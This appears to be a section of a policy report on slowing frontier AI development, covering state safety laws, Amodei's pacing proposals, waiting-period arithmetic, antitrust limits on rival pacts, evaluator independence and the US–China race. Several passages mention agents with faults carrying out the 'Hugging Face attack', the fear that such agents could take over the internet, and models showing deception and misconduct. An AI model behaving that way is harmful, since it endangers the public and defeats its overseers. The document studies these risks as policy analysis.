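Companies can't withdraw from a law as they can from the Accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has similar framework requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. An Illinois law also starts in 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028.

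Whistleblower protection may do more for enforcement than fines. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. A company that wants to hide an incident has more to fear from an engineer who knows about it and can't legally be fired for reporting it.

These laws require developers to disclose their plans and, in Illinois, to give auditors access, but they don't limit the speed of development. A company whose published framework doesn't promise any delay can comply fully and train as fast as before.

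Federal law may eventually replace or extend the state laws. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation, which would keep some pressure on them to do more than the regulations require.

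### Amodei's three steps and who supported them

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the kinds of deception and misconduct that most needed study. By September 2026 he favored slowing down, though still not halting. AI was speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

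His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier developers let in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

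Three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, thought the real test was whether they could agree on what "slow" meant.

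None of them endorsed every step. OpenAI has since gone furthest of the three, with its September pause, its four groups of assessors and its own proposal for limits. Altman also put off listing OpenAI's shares, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Google's chief executive signed the White House Accord for Google, and Musk signed it too. Before signing, Musk had said he expected companies to hold back releases but not research.

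Anthropic let in evaluators and delayed its next model. In November it also went ahead with its share offering, which raised $81 billion, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models after September, on the grounds that they had promised to slow down rather than stop.

### Five principles for a law

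Amodei's November essay turned the second step into an outline for American legislation. Its five principles, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and ABC News describe them, are:

1. Companies must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
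3. Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One version would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

The fourth principle would have the most effect if AI research is accelerating. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build a new model, and each model it uses doubles the speed at which it can build the next. During a waiting period, it keeps using its older models. The table shows how many days after starting work on the first model the developer would finish each later one.

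| Waiting period | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 270 | Day 315 | Day 338 |
| 14 days | Day 277 | Day 329 | Day 359 |
| 60 days | Day 300 | Day 375 | Day 420 |
| 90 days | Day 315 | Day 405 | Day 450 |

If each model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait Anthropic has chosen for itself would delay the fourth model by three weeks, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 16 weeks. A company that waited 90 days could lose its lead if its rivals didn't wait as well. This may explain why Anthropic waits two weeks voluntarily but wants the law to require two or three months. Real models don't double the speed of research each time, so the delays would probably build up more slowly.

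The length of the wait also matters for testing. With 500 runs at a time, testers need about 50 days to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on 20-hour tasks, which fits within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

Such a rule would have to define "new model", or a company could keep training an old one and call the result an update. Inspectors would also have to know which model the company's researchers were using. That is easier to check than most things about AI development, because the company's servers record it.

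On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different sort of limit, under which developers would agree not to cross shared capability thresholds until they could monitor their models better. He would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has never seen, where lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the logarithmic scale he used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea as company policy and asked other leading developers to join.

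Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary tests, which stop being useful once models master them. But a developer could improve its score by training on the test text, so someone else would have to keep that text secret. Perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining, when it learns by trial and error to use tools. This is a serious gap for agents, and OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

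Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei's less drastic proposals may have a better chance after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could still be unenthusiastic about a bill.

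### Why rivals can't just agree to slow down

The companies could agree on a pace among themselves, but that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

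A pact to slow AI development might fall into the automatic category, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court puts in that category. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low prices would lead to dangerous work.

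Lawyers disagree about whether AI is a special case under antitrust law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position hard to defend by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect.

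Much useful cooperation is probably legal already. Companies can share information about attacks, defences and faults in models, much as a 2014 government statement allows them to share information about cyber threats. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down. The antitrust risk begins when companies discuss release dates, training budgets or how capable their next models will be, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But rivals would need to know those things to trust one another to slow down.

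*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, was more open and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

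Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells it in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop a state or a private company from suing.

A law that sets the pace avoids the problem, because companies that obey it haven't agreed on anything with one another. This is a strong practical reason to prefer legislation to a pact. Legislation also covers companies that would refuse to sign a pact.

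### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Ferguson's remark reflects a common suspicion that the leading companies want rules in order to keep others out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that new ones would not survive. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a cartel. Smaller developers have also had reason to feel excluded. Nolan (2026) reported in August that some were unhappy that the White House was keeping its rules for AI private.

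Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. New York's $500 million threshold works this way. An agent company that rents its model would normally have no frontier training to regulate.

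A revenue threshold would exempt Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, even if it built the most capable model in the world. A threshold based on capability or computing power would cover it.

Who benefits from a speed limit also depends on its design. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability until safety improves, the leader stops first and the others can catch up. People who worry about entrenched companies should therefore prefer capability thresholds, which OpenAI proposes and Amodei's fifth principle includes. A required wait between models, such as 90 days, would do more to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei's fourth principle includes a waiting period. Even under a capability threshold, expensive testing could keep out newcomers that try to reach it, unless the government paid for some of the testing.

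Sacks challenged the two companies to slow down voluntarily if they meant what they said. They have since slowed down somewhat, to their own disadvantage, which makes it less likely that they only wanted protection from competitors.

### Who should set the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei design the remedy. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they got in its way. Supervisors work in banks because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. Without a similar law and the threat of fines, he expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before Enron collapsed.

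Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the AI companies paid evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators would depend financially on the companies they inspect. If evaluators earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at those companies.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. These connections show how few people are both qualified for the work and entirely independent. They aren't evidence that anyone has softened a report, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's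 own risk assessments.

Karpf is less convincing when he claims that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and the November one called for government power to block models and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf wrote before the November essay appeared, but his point about money still holds, because government-licensed testers could depend on the companies for their fees.

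The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency pays its examiners from fees that it charges all the banks it supervises, so a bank can't choose its examiner or stop paying one it dislikes. Congress could fund AI evaluators in the same way and let Anthropic and OpenAI give evidence about the rules but not write them.

### Whether China would pull ahead

Trump objects that America can't risk slowing down. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the Accord, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). China's leaders haven't welcomed the idea of pacing either. Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

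Amodei partly accepts the objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers will overtake them. He estimates the lead at six to twelve months and wants to preserve it with export controls on chips. The lead may be shorter, since the gap ranged from three to ten months in the comparisons of open-weight models described earlier. In the illustration above, a 90-day wait delayed the fourth model by almost four months, which would fit within an eight-month lead but not a three-month one.

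*Against racing to AGI* disputes that the winner would take all, and argues that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely and leaves too little time for safety research to work. It recommends cooperation between states, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, to get most of the benefits at much lower risk. Trump could reply that this depends on China cooperating, but some of the argument holds even if China refuses, because an American system that its makers can't control would be dangerous to Americans even if it arrived first.

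A state's lead affects how willing it is to stop. Take the earlier game in which winning is worth 1, losing costs 1 and doom costs 9, and let *p* be a country's chance of winning if both build and *q* the chance of doom. Racing is then worth

(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1) − 9*q*,

and a moratorium that both sides keep is worth 0. Two evenly matched countries would both prefer the moratorium at any risk of doom. A country with an 80% chance of winning would prefer it only if the risk were above about 6%, and one certain to win only above 10%. The country behind would always prefer it. So America has least reason to agree when its lead is large, which is also when it can best afford to slow down.

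The calculation assumes that neither side cheats. A government that doubted this would demand inspections of data centres, or at least reliable information about how many chips the other side was using for training. The United States and China have done much less so far. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
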